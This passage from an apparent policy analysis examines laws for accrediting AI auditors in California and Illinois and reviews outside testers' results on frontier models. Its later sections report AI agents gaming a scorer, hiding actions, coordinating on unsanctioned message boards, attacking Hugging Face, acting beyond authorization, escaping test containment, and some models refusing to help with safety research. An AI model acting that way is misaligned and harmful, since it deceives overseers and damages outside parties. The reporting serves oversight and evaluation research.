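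More time also doesn't necessarily make auditors readier, because they have to improve faster than their work gets harder. They probably can for compliance audits, since checking whether a company ran a promised test on the promised date is much the same job for a large model as for a small one. Someone who learned to read developers' test logs in 2026 would still be useful in 2030. But if auditors learned to elicit dangerous capabilities in 2026 and then waited four years for the law to create a job, they would have to relearn much of that skill on models that behave quite differently.

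## Telling good auditors from bad: standards and accreditation in the laws of 2026

Some opponents of mandatory audits accept that good auditors may exist but argue that nobody can reliably identify them. If so, a developer could hire a bad auditor in good faith, and customers and regulators would have little reason to trust any auditor's report.

Frontier developers can probably identify good auditors better than anyone else. Their staff run dangerous-capability tests themselves, and an hour's interview would give them a fair idea of whether an applicant could do the same. A hospital that buys software built on the developer's model has no such staff. This matters because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. If outsiders can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, a developer gets no credit for buying the thorough one, and careful audit firms lose business to cheap ones.

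### How accreditation works in other fields

Other industries deal with this problem through accreditation. A town that wants its drinking water tested for lead, for example, can hire an accredited laboratory without knowing any chemistry. To become accredited, a laboratory can apply to an accreditation body, which checks it against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories. Assessors visit the laboratory, watch the staff at work and check that they calibrate their instruments. The laboratory also has to analyze samples whose lead content only the test's organizers know. If its results are too far off, or a later visit finds serious faults, the accreditation body can suspend or withdraw its accreditation.

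Accreditation requires a written standard, a body competent to check auditors against it, and the power to withdraw recognition. AI auditing has part of such a standard in ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets requirements for organizations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies and procedures for developing or using AI. An accreditation body could use it to judge firms that do something like a compliance audit, but it would be little help in judging whether a tester can elicit a dangerous capability.

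Auditors could be tested with something like the laboratory's blind samples. A government institute could train a model to hide a certain ability, such as writing working attack code, and give it to several testing firms without telling them what to look for. A firm that found nothing would need to improve. The test would be imperfect, because hidden abilities may be easier or harder to bring out than ones a model acquires in ordinary training, but it would measure skill directly.

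The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) quotes a 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended developing certifications for AI auditors. Until the field agreed on standards, the agency wanted auditors to "show their work" so that others could evaluate it.

### What AB 1405 asks of an auditor

California's auditor register began as AB 1405, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025. Her first version had each auditor list the kinds of AI system it was "qualified to audit". By the first hearing she had agreed to change this to the kinds it was "enrolling to audit", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The new wording was more accurate, because the state would not have checked whether the auditor was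 qualified.

The July 2025 version of AB 1405 came close to the federal agency's advice. It would have required an auditor to describe its methods in enough detail for a third party to judge whether its audits met recognized industry standards, and to supply documents supporting any claims about the audits' accuracy. Legislators weakened both duties when they rewrote the bill in August 2026. The signed law requires an auditor to name the standards it applies and describe the basis for its claims, and allows it to redact trade secrets.

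In the rest of the application, the auditor gives its name and contact details, the California laws under which it conducts audits, any certifications it holds, and a description of its services in up to 500 words. The Government Operations Agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The law doesn't require the agency to test applicants or verify what they write.

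The August rewrite added a duty of competence. The people a firm assigns to an audit must together have the knowledge and skills the job requires, including any specialized expertise. But the firm itself decides whether its team meets this standard. The agency never has to establish that a firm deserves its place on the register, and it may learn that a team falls short only if someone reports the firm for misconduct. It can then investigate and, after giving the firm a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal, strike it from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. The agency may also adopt further professional standards, including standards of competence.

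The law also requires auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". No appropriate standards are available for much of the work at a frontier developer, so an audit firm can largely choose its own method.

Legislators removed several other safeguards in August. The earlier version forbade auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations and restricted what they could do with confidential information. It also barred them from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The signed law has no such express rules on misrepresentation or confidentiality, and it forbids an individual auditor from seeking or accepting a job with the company only during the audit. However, auditors must now describe what they did not assess and any material gaps in their access. This could reduce false assurance, but the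 report goes to the audited company, which doesn't have to publish it.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards, which already forbid taking on work they aren't competent to do. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The board is well placed to spot a conflict of interest, but it may not recognize a poor review of a bioweapons test. Homewood and colleagues also rated large accounting firms low on AI expertise. The legislative record lists the board among the bill's opponents without giving its reasons.

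Cost could affect who registers. The agency expected the 2025 version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the system. If 20 firms split $5 million equally, each would pay $250,000 a year, a minor expense for a large accounting firm but a serious one for a small testing body. With 200 firms, the fee would be $25,000. The state may also pay much of the cost itself.

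### The complaint that a register was premature

In 2025, a coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechCA, another trade association, called AB 1405 premature. According to a summary in the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's analysis for a July 8 hearing, the coalition argued that the bill would mandate audits before there were comprehensive standards, qualified auditors or clear oversight, and that the field lacked qualified personnel. The last objection is closer to a claim about skill than most of what the associations wrote about SB 1047 and SB 53.

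However, AB 1405 did not require anyone to be audited. The coalition may have had other bills in mind, such as AB 1018, which would have required audits that only enrolled auditors could perform. The coalition wanted the state to encourage voluntary outside reviews and self-assessments so the field could develop before audits became compulsory.

The coalition also complained that AB 1405 set no meaningful professional requirements for auditors. This was a fair criticism of the 2025 text, but it was a reason to strengthen the bill. In a joint letter, four of the opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA, said a proper system needed certified professionals who were accountable for misconduct, kept information confidential, stayed independent and followed clear standards. The letter also repeated the phrase "virtually non-existent" from the campaign against AB 1018.

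The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes this letter and uses it to argue for legislation. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to mandatory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them and ensuring that auditors are competent. The rewritten AB 1405 included some of what the four associations had asked for, including rules on independence and a way to remove bad auditors. It did not provide certification or standards, and it dropped the confidentiality rules that the associations had considered inadequate.

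The Business Software Alliance (2025) made a similar argument in a letter of August 14. It opposed AB 1405 partly on the grounds that AI auditing lacked "a robust framework for governing the professional conduct of AI auditors", but the bill was meant to create such a framework. The alliance's complaint about standards was better founded. It wanted them to come from international bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). One ISO committee had already published more than 20 standards on AI, and the alliance feared that California's rules would conflict with them.

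Anthropic supported AB 1405, calling it a "simple but important step" towards a group of qualified organizations that could audit compliance with state law. OpenAI does not appear in the bill's list of supporters or opponents.

### SB 813 and the commission that disappeared

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 was more ambitious than a register, and legislators changed it more. Under the 2025 version, the Attorney General would have approved private organizations to certify AI models as safe. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Developers would have had a strong incentive to look for a lenient certifier, so the state's ability to recognize a bad one would have mattered a great deal.

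By June 2026 the bill instead provided for a seven-member state commission of people from business, academia, civil society, labor, the accountancy board and the Attorney General's office. The commission would have written two sets of standards for auditors to apply, one covering compliance with state law and a higher one describing models that went well beyond it. The state would have recognized the most capable auditors as independent verification organizations, which could judge models against the higher standards.

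The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that the commission could judge standards and audit methods for fields as different as health care, finance and transportation, writing that "no seven individuals" could have enough expertise. As in the debate over SB 1047, an association was questioning the state's knowledge rather than the auditors'. The objection had some merit, but a commission can hire staff and consult specialists, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that working groups could draft the standards. TechNet worried more about conflicting rules, since Ohio was considering a similar system and Connecticut a pilot program.

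On August 24, 2026, legislators cut the commission and both sets of standards. They kept the verification organizations and gave the job of choosing them to the Government Operations Agency, which also runs the AB 1405 register. SB 813 as signed gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria.

An applicant must submit evidence of its competence and explain the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. The organization may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending organizations or ending their recognition, for reasons including cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts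 doubt on their competence.

This system is closer to real accreditation than AB 1405's, because the agency assesses an organization's competence before recognizing it. Its quality will depend on criteria that don't exist yet and on who helps write them. The law requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers would bring the hands-on experience that Anthropic once said state agencies lacked, but their employers may later choose among the organizations that qualify. It would be safer to let the engineers advise on what makes a good test than to give them a say over particular applicants.

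### The Business Software Alliance's letter on SB 813

The day after the cuts, the Business Software Alliance (2026) wrote to McNerney that it still opposed SB 813 and argued that the bill lacked adequate safeguards to ensure that verification organizations were competent and credible. It said the bill did not require a minimum level of experience, a record of successful work on comparable jobs, accreditation under a recognized system, or independent validation of the applicant's methods.

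The association was right that the bill told the agency what to consider but set no minimum standard for applicants. It also had good reason to worry about the consequences. Courts and customers may treat state recognition as a sign of quality, so recognizing a poor auditor could do more harm than leaving it to find clients on its own. The agency could still fill these gaps, because it may consider more than the law lists.

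It is less clear whether the agency should fill all four. Accreditation would be useful where a suitable standard exists, and a blind test could help validate an applicant's methods. But a record of comparable jobs is hard to get because the field has so few of them. If the agency required such a record in 2028, it might recognize only a handful of firms that developers had already chosen to work with, and a new firm with excellent staff could not qualify.

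In the same letter, the association also welcomed the August cuts, including the removal of the state's standards. This was consistent with its request for stronger evidence of auditors' competence, because it wanted the standards to come from international bodies. But the removal took away one way for others to judge auditors' work, and the international standards it preferred don't yet cover much of what a frontier auditor would need to know.

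It also had two concerns besides competence that better auditors would not have resolved. It feared that audits would become compulsory in practice, because a court could consider them in a lawsuit, and it preferred companies to assess their own systems.

### What the letter shows about OpenAI and Microsoft

A policy director signed the letter for an association of more than 40 companies, most of which sell business software and don't train frontier models. A footnote in the letter lists OpenAI, Microsoft and Cohere among the members. An association can take a position that some of its members dislike or have never discussed, so OpenAI's membership doesn't mean that it thinks outside auditors are incompetent.

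The association's letter is poor evidence that OpenAI dislikes the voluntary scheme in California's SB 813. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that in 2026 OpenAI publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, which requires a yearly outside audit. The committee's July list of positions on SB 813 names OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent. OpenAI may still dislike the California scheme, for example because it wants the same rules everywhere.

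Membership is still some evidence of a company's views, because members help pay for the association's lobbying, and a member who strongly disagreed could say so publicly or leave. The letter shows that OpenAI and Microsoft belonged to a group that argued against SB 813, and perhaps that they didn't mind enough to object. Legislators would have to ask each company to learn what it thinks of auditors.

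### Illinois and Congress

Illinois legislators required yearly audits in SB 315, starting in 2028, without waiting for a register of auditors. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls in detail. The lead auditor must sign the report.

The account of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions no license, minimum experience or accreditation for auditors. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which has a settled meaning in financial auditing but not yet in frontier AI. An auditor could reasonably borrow accounting's general rules about evidence and independence, but those rules don't cover how to judge the quality of a developer's test for bioweapons risk.

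Illinois relies on disclosure instead. Because the report has to name the audit team and describe its methods, state officials can see if nobody on the team has ever tested a model. They will see this only after the audit, but the disclosure may still lead the developer to choose its auditor more carefully the following year. Officials also need some expertise to judge the methods.

Anthropic also supported SB 315. Support from two leading developers suggests they don't see the lack of accredited auditors as a reason to forgo audits. It doesn't prove they have confidence in the auditors, since a developer that chooses its own auditor may not mind if the law is vague about who qualifies.

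The draft Great American AI Act has a fuller accreditation system than either state. CAISI, the federal institute that tests frontier models, would license auditors and set their qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice. It would also receive their audit results and could suspend or revoke their licenses. Because CAISI's staff test models themselves, they would be better placed than California's agency to notice that an applicant was bad at testing.

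| Measure | What an auditor must show | Who recognizes it | How it can lose recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | Information about itself and its methods | Government Operations Agency, without testing competence | Removal from the register after a violation |
| SB 813 | Competence, methods, technical staff and independence, under criteria due by 2028 | Government Operations Agency | Suspension or termination |
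| Illinois SB 315 | Audit standards followed, with team and methods disclosed in the report | The developer chooses | No license to lose in the committee's account |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Federal qualifications and standards of practice | CAISI | Suspension or revocation of its license |

Anthropic made a similar proposal in its June 2026 framework. It wanted the federal government to publish standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and provide resources to new organizations that want to become evaluators. It also wanted each evaluator to publish a review of the developer's risk report, stating any disagreements. Other experts could then judge the evaluator by its published work, even before a licensing system existed.

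### Which should come first

Together, the associations' objections can look circular, because a legislator who accepted all of them could neither require audits nor prepare for them. The Business Software Alliance opposed the audits in SB 53 partly because auditors had no uniform standards and businesses had no established way to choose a good auditor. It then opposed AB 1405 and SB 813, which would have helped fill those gaps, partly because California had not yet decided which uses of AI needed an outside audit. It also thought audit methods had to mature before the state began recognizing auditors.

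The best defense of the associations is that they were describing how auditing can develop without a law to start it. Companies first buy voluntary audits, and auditors learn from them. Standards bodies then write down what works, accreditation bodies check auditing firms against the standards, and legislators can require audits once there are enough accredited firms. If a state chooses auditors too early, it may favor whichever methods are popular that year. This is a serious risk because the models change quickly and a method with official backing can be hard to get rid of.

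The weak point of this sequence is the first step, because the companies that most need a voluntary audit are the least likely to buy one. The associations proposed nothing to make reluctant developers take part.

In its 2025 analysis of AB 1405, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered them with the example of New York City, which passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of software used in hiring. The committee credited that law with creating much of the existing audit market, including firms such as Holistic AI and Babl. The example supports the view that demand for audits can come before a mature auditing profession. But those audits mostly compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes, which is far easier than judging a frontier developer's safety work. The market also stayed small. Miller (2025), in *California AI bill could jumpstart audit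 industry, but big tech isn't happy*, reported that only a handful of companies provided independent audits to makers of automated-decision tools.

Anthropic suggested a better way out of the circle in 2024. It wrote that nobody yet knew which standards to test AI systems against, and that "the way to learn that is to prototype such a regime". California could do this under SB 813. For example, the agency could recognize a few organizations for two years, provided they pass a blind test and publish their methods, and then revise its criteria based on their work. This would also help the agency learn which standards are missing, which would be hard to do by waiting.

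### Qualifications that are too strict or too loose

Microsoft's German subsidiary had objected that the EU's draft Code set too rigid a list of qualifications for evaluators, while an association to which Microsoft belongs objected to SB 813 because its qualifications were too loose. The documents have different authors, and the association speaks for dozens of other companies, so the two objections don't establish that the industry will object to any qualifications.

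The two objections are also compatible. Microsoft was mainly worried about individuals' credentials, such as a PhD, while the Business Software Alliance wanted evidence about organizations, such as their past work and whether anyone had validated their methods. A good security firm might employ several people who never finished university, and so do well when judged on its work but badly when judged on its staff's degrees.

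The laws would also have used the qualifications for different purposes. The March 2025 draft of the EU Code would have required a qualified evaluator for many models before they could go on the market, so strict qualifications could have delayed a release. In California, state recognition is a voluntary mark of quality, which is of no use to the people who rely on it if anyone can get it. It therefore makes sense to worry about qualifications being too strict under the EU draft and too loose in California.

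Microsoft wrote in April 2025 that no standards existed for measuring an evaluator's ability. If that was still true in August 2026, the accreditation that the Business Software Alliance asked for would have had little to check model evaluators against. A blind test would let an accreditation body check their ability without relying on degrees. A self-taught security specialist could pass it, and a firm with an impressive client list but no skill at elicitation would probably fail.

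## What outside testers have found, missed and got wrong

Whether outsiders lack the skill to test frontier models is partly a factual question, and by autumn 2026 they had published enough results to check it. The most useful cases are those where a developer and an outsider tested the same model for the same thing. If only the outsider ran the test, good work shows that outsiders can do the job, but poor work doesn't show whether the developer's staff would have done better.

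### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

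AISI was careful about what it inferred. It gave the model up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) and noted that the model was still improving as it approached that limit. The network had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI did not claim that the model could break into a well-defended company. The model also failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure did not show that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment, as an inexperienced tester might have reported.

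Anthropic gave AISI a version of Mythos Preview from later in its development. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had taken over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The April result was therefore not the upper limit of the model's ability.

But with only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six might be partly luck. AISI's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also changed slightly. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives two completions of The Last Ones in ten attempts, and AISI's May report gives three.

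Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software, according to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by the research organization Epoch AI. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch. That gap is smaller than the difference between Mythos Preview's 68.6% and the 73% AISI had published for it in April, so it is weak evidence of which model is better. But the results do suggest that Mythos Preview was less exceptional on short tasks than on long attacks.

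An outside tester is well placed to make such comparisons because several developers give it access to their models before release, whereas a developer has such access only to its own models.

Two outside testers have also independently reached similar answers. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. When it ran a similar calculation on METR's results for software tasks, it got 4.2 months. Neither figure is exact, but such close agreement would be surprising if one of the testers were incompetent.

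### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, copies of its models that work through a task on their own. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

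OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had more than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and computing worth roughly $400,000. They could not question the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

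The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Many of the agents on the board had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, so they looked for a general way to fool the scorer. They spent much of their effort trying to get around a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents also disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale.

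Several details suggest skilled work. OpenAI had said it didn't have enough time and computing power to reconstruct when each action took place. The investigators found a way to estimate the times and checked it against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. They also tested whether their data was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript behind each one. When they told OpenAI that an earlier set of about 285 transcripts had gaps, OpenAI supplied a much larger set.

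The investigators also made mistakes, such as taking "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects and learning only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They had to leave most of the reading to their own AI agents, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. Those agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and Wijk and colleagues expect that others remain. OpenAI's staff would have faced the same amount of text, so this problem has more to do with the size of the incident than with who investigated it.

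OpenAI published its own report on the incident, but the two reports don't allow a fair comparison of insiders and outsiders, because OpenAI drew partly on the outsiders' findings and the outsiders did not check OpenAI's claims. The agreement also excluded some questions from the investigation, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The case is good evidence that outsiders can reconstruct what happened from a developer's records, which is a large part of a compliance audit, but it doesn't show that they can judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough.

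### OpenAI and AISI on whether GPT-6 Astra stays within bounds

After the attack, OpenAI built a new test of whether a model will exceed its authorization when given a hard or impossible task. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI reported that Astra never went beyond the authorized target, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48% of the time.

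AISI found the opposite trend. In simulations it reported on September 28, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than OpenAI's previous models did.

Both results can be correct, because OpenAI and AISI gave the models different tasks and different opportunities to misbehave, and a model can misbehave in one kind of task but not another. The version matters as well. The software vendor MindStudio reports that Astra pursued unauthorized actions in 2 of 500 runs of simulated hacking challenges, down from 60 of 499 in an earlier configuration. If that is right, changing the configuration alone can cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%.

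The disagreement shows why a second tester is useful. OpenAI had designed its test around the last incident, and a reader who saw only OpenAI's 0% result would have expected Astra to stay within bounds more reliably than it did in AISI's simulations. The disagreement does not show that AISI's staff are better testers than OpenAI's. To establish that, each would have to run the other's test on the same version of the model.

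OpenAI included outside findings in Astra's system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. The findings include simulated attacks on the volunteers who maintain open-source software, fake identities, and cases where Astra asked for permission and went ahead without getting it. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticizes OpenAI for leaving these findings out of the launch announcement. That complaint is about publicity, and OpenAI's staff may well have seen some of the behavior themselves. Vague instructions do not fully explain the behavior, because AISI saw Astra exceed its limits in a minority of cases even when the task spelled them out, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

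Some outside results favored OpenAI. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group. OpenAI also relies on outside testers for some of its safety claims. In its safety overview, it cites internal and external testing as evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak, which means using prompts to get around its safeguards.

Outsiders sometimes find a problem they weren't looking for. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with the research at all. Frequent refusals are also a problem for a company that wants AI to speed up its safety work. The sabotage finding is less informative, because a model that sabotages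 only under rarer conditions would have passed.

### What OpenAI's engineering added on ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence that developers have useful inside knowledge comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs AI benchmarks, uses the games to test models and scores them on how many levels they complete and how many moves they need compared with a person.

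On September 3, 2026, ARC Prize published two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra. One set used ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's model. The model can carry forward only the notes it writes down, so it loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other set let the model use features OpenAI designed for carrying information forward, which keep its private reasoning available from one move to the next and condense a long history to make room.

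The scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI's engineering raised the best score by 37 points, from 62.7% to 99.9%, and the low-effort score by 80 points. It also cut the cost of the best run from $26,000 to about $19,000. Extra reasoning under the standard set-up never came close to making up the difference in scores.

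OpenAI had discovered the effect in July, while trying to understand why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games but well at others. Its researchers read through the model's attempts, starting from ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model, and noticed that it kept having to work out the game again. They knew what to look for because they knew how the model normally handles a long task, an advantage that engineers who built the model might be expected to have. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

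But OpenAI could easily share the advantage, because both features were already part of its products, and it recommended that other testers switch them on. Five weeks later, ARC Prize ran Astra both ways. It needed to know which features to use, but it didn't need to have built the model. OpenAI had given METR similar help in June, with a guide to setting up its models for outside assessors.

Outsiders have also raised scores substantially without a developer's help. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Duke University had models record every move in a log file and write code to search it. Agents with the log scored 16 to 21 points higher, depending on the model, than agents with the same tools but no log. With GPT-5.5, the method averaged 41.2% on the public games. OpenAI reports a score of 0.4% for that model under ARC Prize's set-up, but the comparison is rough because the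 Duke agent had coding tools. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the method reached 97.4%, counting the better of two attempts at each game.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%, completed every level using the Duke method. Strands was promoting its own software, and it used the 25 public games, which developers can study in advance.

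A tester can also make a model look better than it is. The Decoder reported that in an earlier experiment with Duke, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which someone had built a special set-up and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score partly measured the skill of the person who built the set-up. This objection applies less to the Duke log because its instructions are short and not written for any particular game.

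The right set-up depends on the purpose of the test. ARC Prize uses the standard one to compare developers' models on equal terms. A tester checking whether a model is dangerous needs to know how well it performs with the best tools a user could give it. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored 80% on a test of dangerous ability, a gap like Astra's would determine whether the safeguards were required.

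However, ARC-AGI-3 does not measure danger. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Remembering earlier reasoning helps a lot in a game that takes hundreds of moves, but it might add little to a model's answer to a single virology question. The 37 points show that the set-up can matter a great deal, but they are a poor estimate of how much an outsider would miss in a test for weapons risks.

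A neutral tester also made it possible to correct a misleading comparison. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains the mistake and admits that TNW had made it too. On the standard set-up Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a dramatic improvement on 7.8%. Anyone could check this because ARC Prize had tested both models the same way.

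### Three estimates for one model

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and gave estimates of about 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for its time horizon (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Estimates this far apart can look like a failure of skill.

The figures differ because the model cheated on some tasks by exploiting bugs in the test or extracting hidden information about the answers. METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards the five tasks it cheated on, since it solved three of the remaining five.

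METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. That may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, but with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR's estimate for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes (METR).

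A developer that ran the same tasks would also have to choose how to count cheating attempts, and experience building models would not make that choice obvious. Inside knowledge could help a little, because the developer might word the instructions so that the model cheats less, and METR thinks wording affects the rate of cheating. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A less competent tester might have missed the cheating and reported the largest number, or published only the smallest.

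AISI has the same problem. In July it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Its staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results. AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in these evaluations, though it can't know about cheating that its staff missed.

METR made a questionable judgment in the same post. It found that Sol cheated and hid misbehavior, and that OpenAI had caught and reported such incidents. METR called this "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems, such as a model that systematically seeks power. OpenAI later told the Hugging Face investigators that on June 26, the date of METR's post, a model first gained administrator access to the system where agents would set up their message board. Agents had been using other unsanctioned boards in training since May. METR mentioned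 neither the administrator access nor any of the boards in its post.

The attack on Hugging Face followed about two weeks later. It makes METR's reassurance look premature, though it doesn't refute METR outright, because METR was writing about worse tendencies than the attack showed. People who worry that audits give false comfort can fairly cite that reassurance. Poor elicitation did not cause the mistake. METR had relied on the incidents OpenAI chose to share, and it warned in the same post that a pre-release test could not establish how good a company's monitoring was. OpenAI's own staff, who had far more information, did not prevent the attack either.

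### Tests that reached real people and companies

The most serious failures of outside testers concern containment, which means keeping a model inside the test. From July 25 to 28, 2026, AISI did 122 test runs of seven models on two simulated networks. It later found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical report, which the software developer Willison quotes. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no harm to anyone. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents targeted real people and organizations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some, both in versions that their developers do not sell.

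In its account of the incident, AISI said it exists to uncover this kind of behavior in a controlled evaluation. The finding was valuable, but a test in which agents try to reach real people is not fully controlled. On October 1, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

A private cybersecurity tester also reported that models had exploited parts of the open internet, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

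These cases count against the outsiders involved, because anyone who tests a model's hacking ability has to be able to contain the model. Containing it takes a different skill from measuring its ability accurately. AISI interpreted its Mythos Preview results well in April, but three months later its agents reached the live internet.

But the developers' record is no better. The Hugging Face attack began in an evaluation that OpenAI ran on its own systems, and the agents broke into a real company. Comparing OpenAI's failure rate with that of outside testers would be unfair, since OpenAI ran far more agents and used a different test. Still, nothing in these cases suggests that the public would be safer if only developers ran such tests. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

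Containment matters much less for the state laws, because a compliance auditor doesn't run hacking agents. It becomes a serious concern when a law requires model evaluations, as the EU code does. Lawmakers could then require any tester, including the developer, to show that its test environment is secure before testing begins.

### Faulty tasks and settings

Testers can also get a wrong result because the test itself is faulty. For example, the people who built ExploitGym included its impossible tasks by accident. Wijk and colleagues explain that it isn't always easy to tell whether an attacker could exploit a given weakness in a program.

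If ten of the fifty tasks in a test are impossible, a perfect model that doesn't cheat scores 80%, and its developer may spend weeks looking for a weakness that isn't there. Spotting such tasks takes knowledge of computer security. Experience training a frontier model would help only indirectly, for instance if an engineer became suspicious when several strong models failed the same task.

A developer can also get the settings wrong, even for its own model, where inside knowledge ought to help most. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. OpenAI published the correction, so others could stop relying on the old scores.

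### Which cases become public

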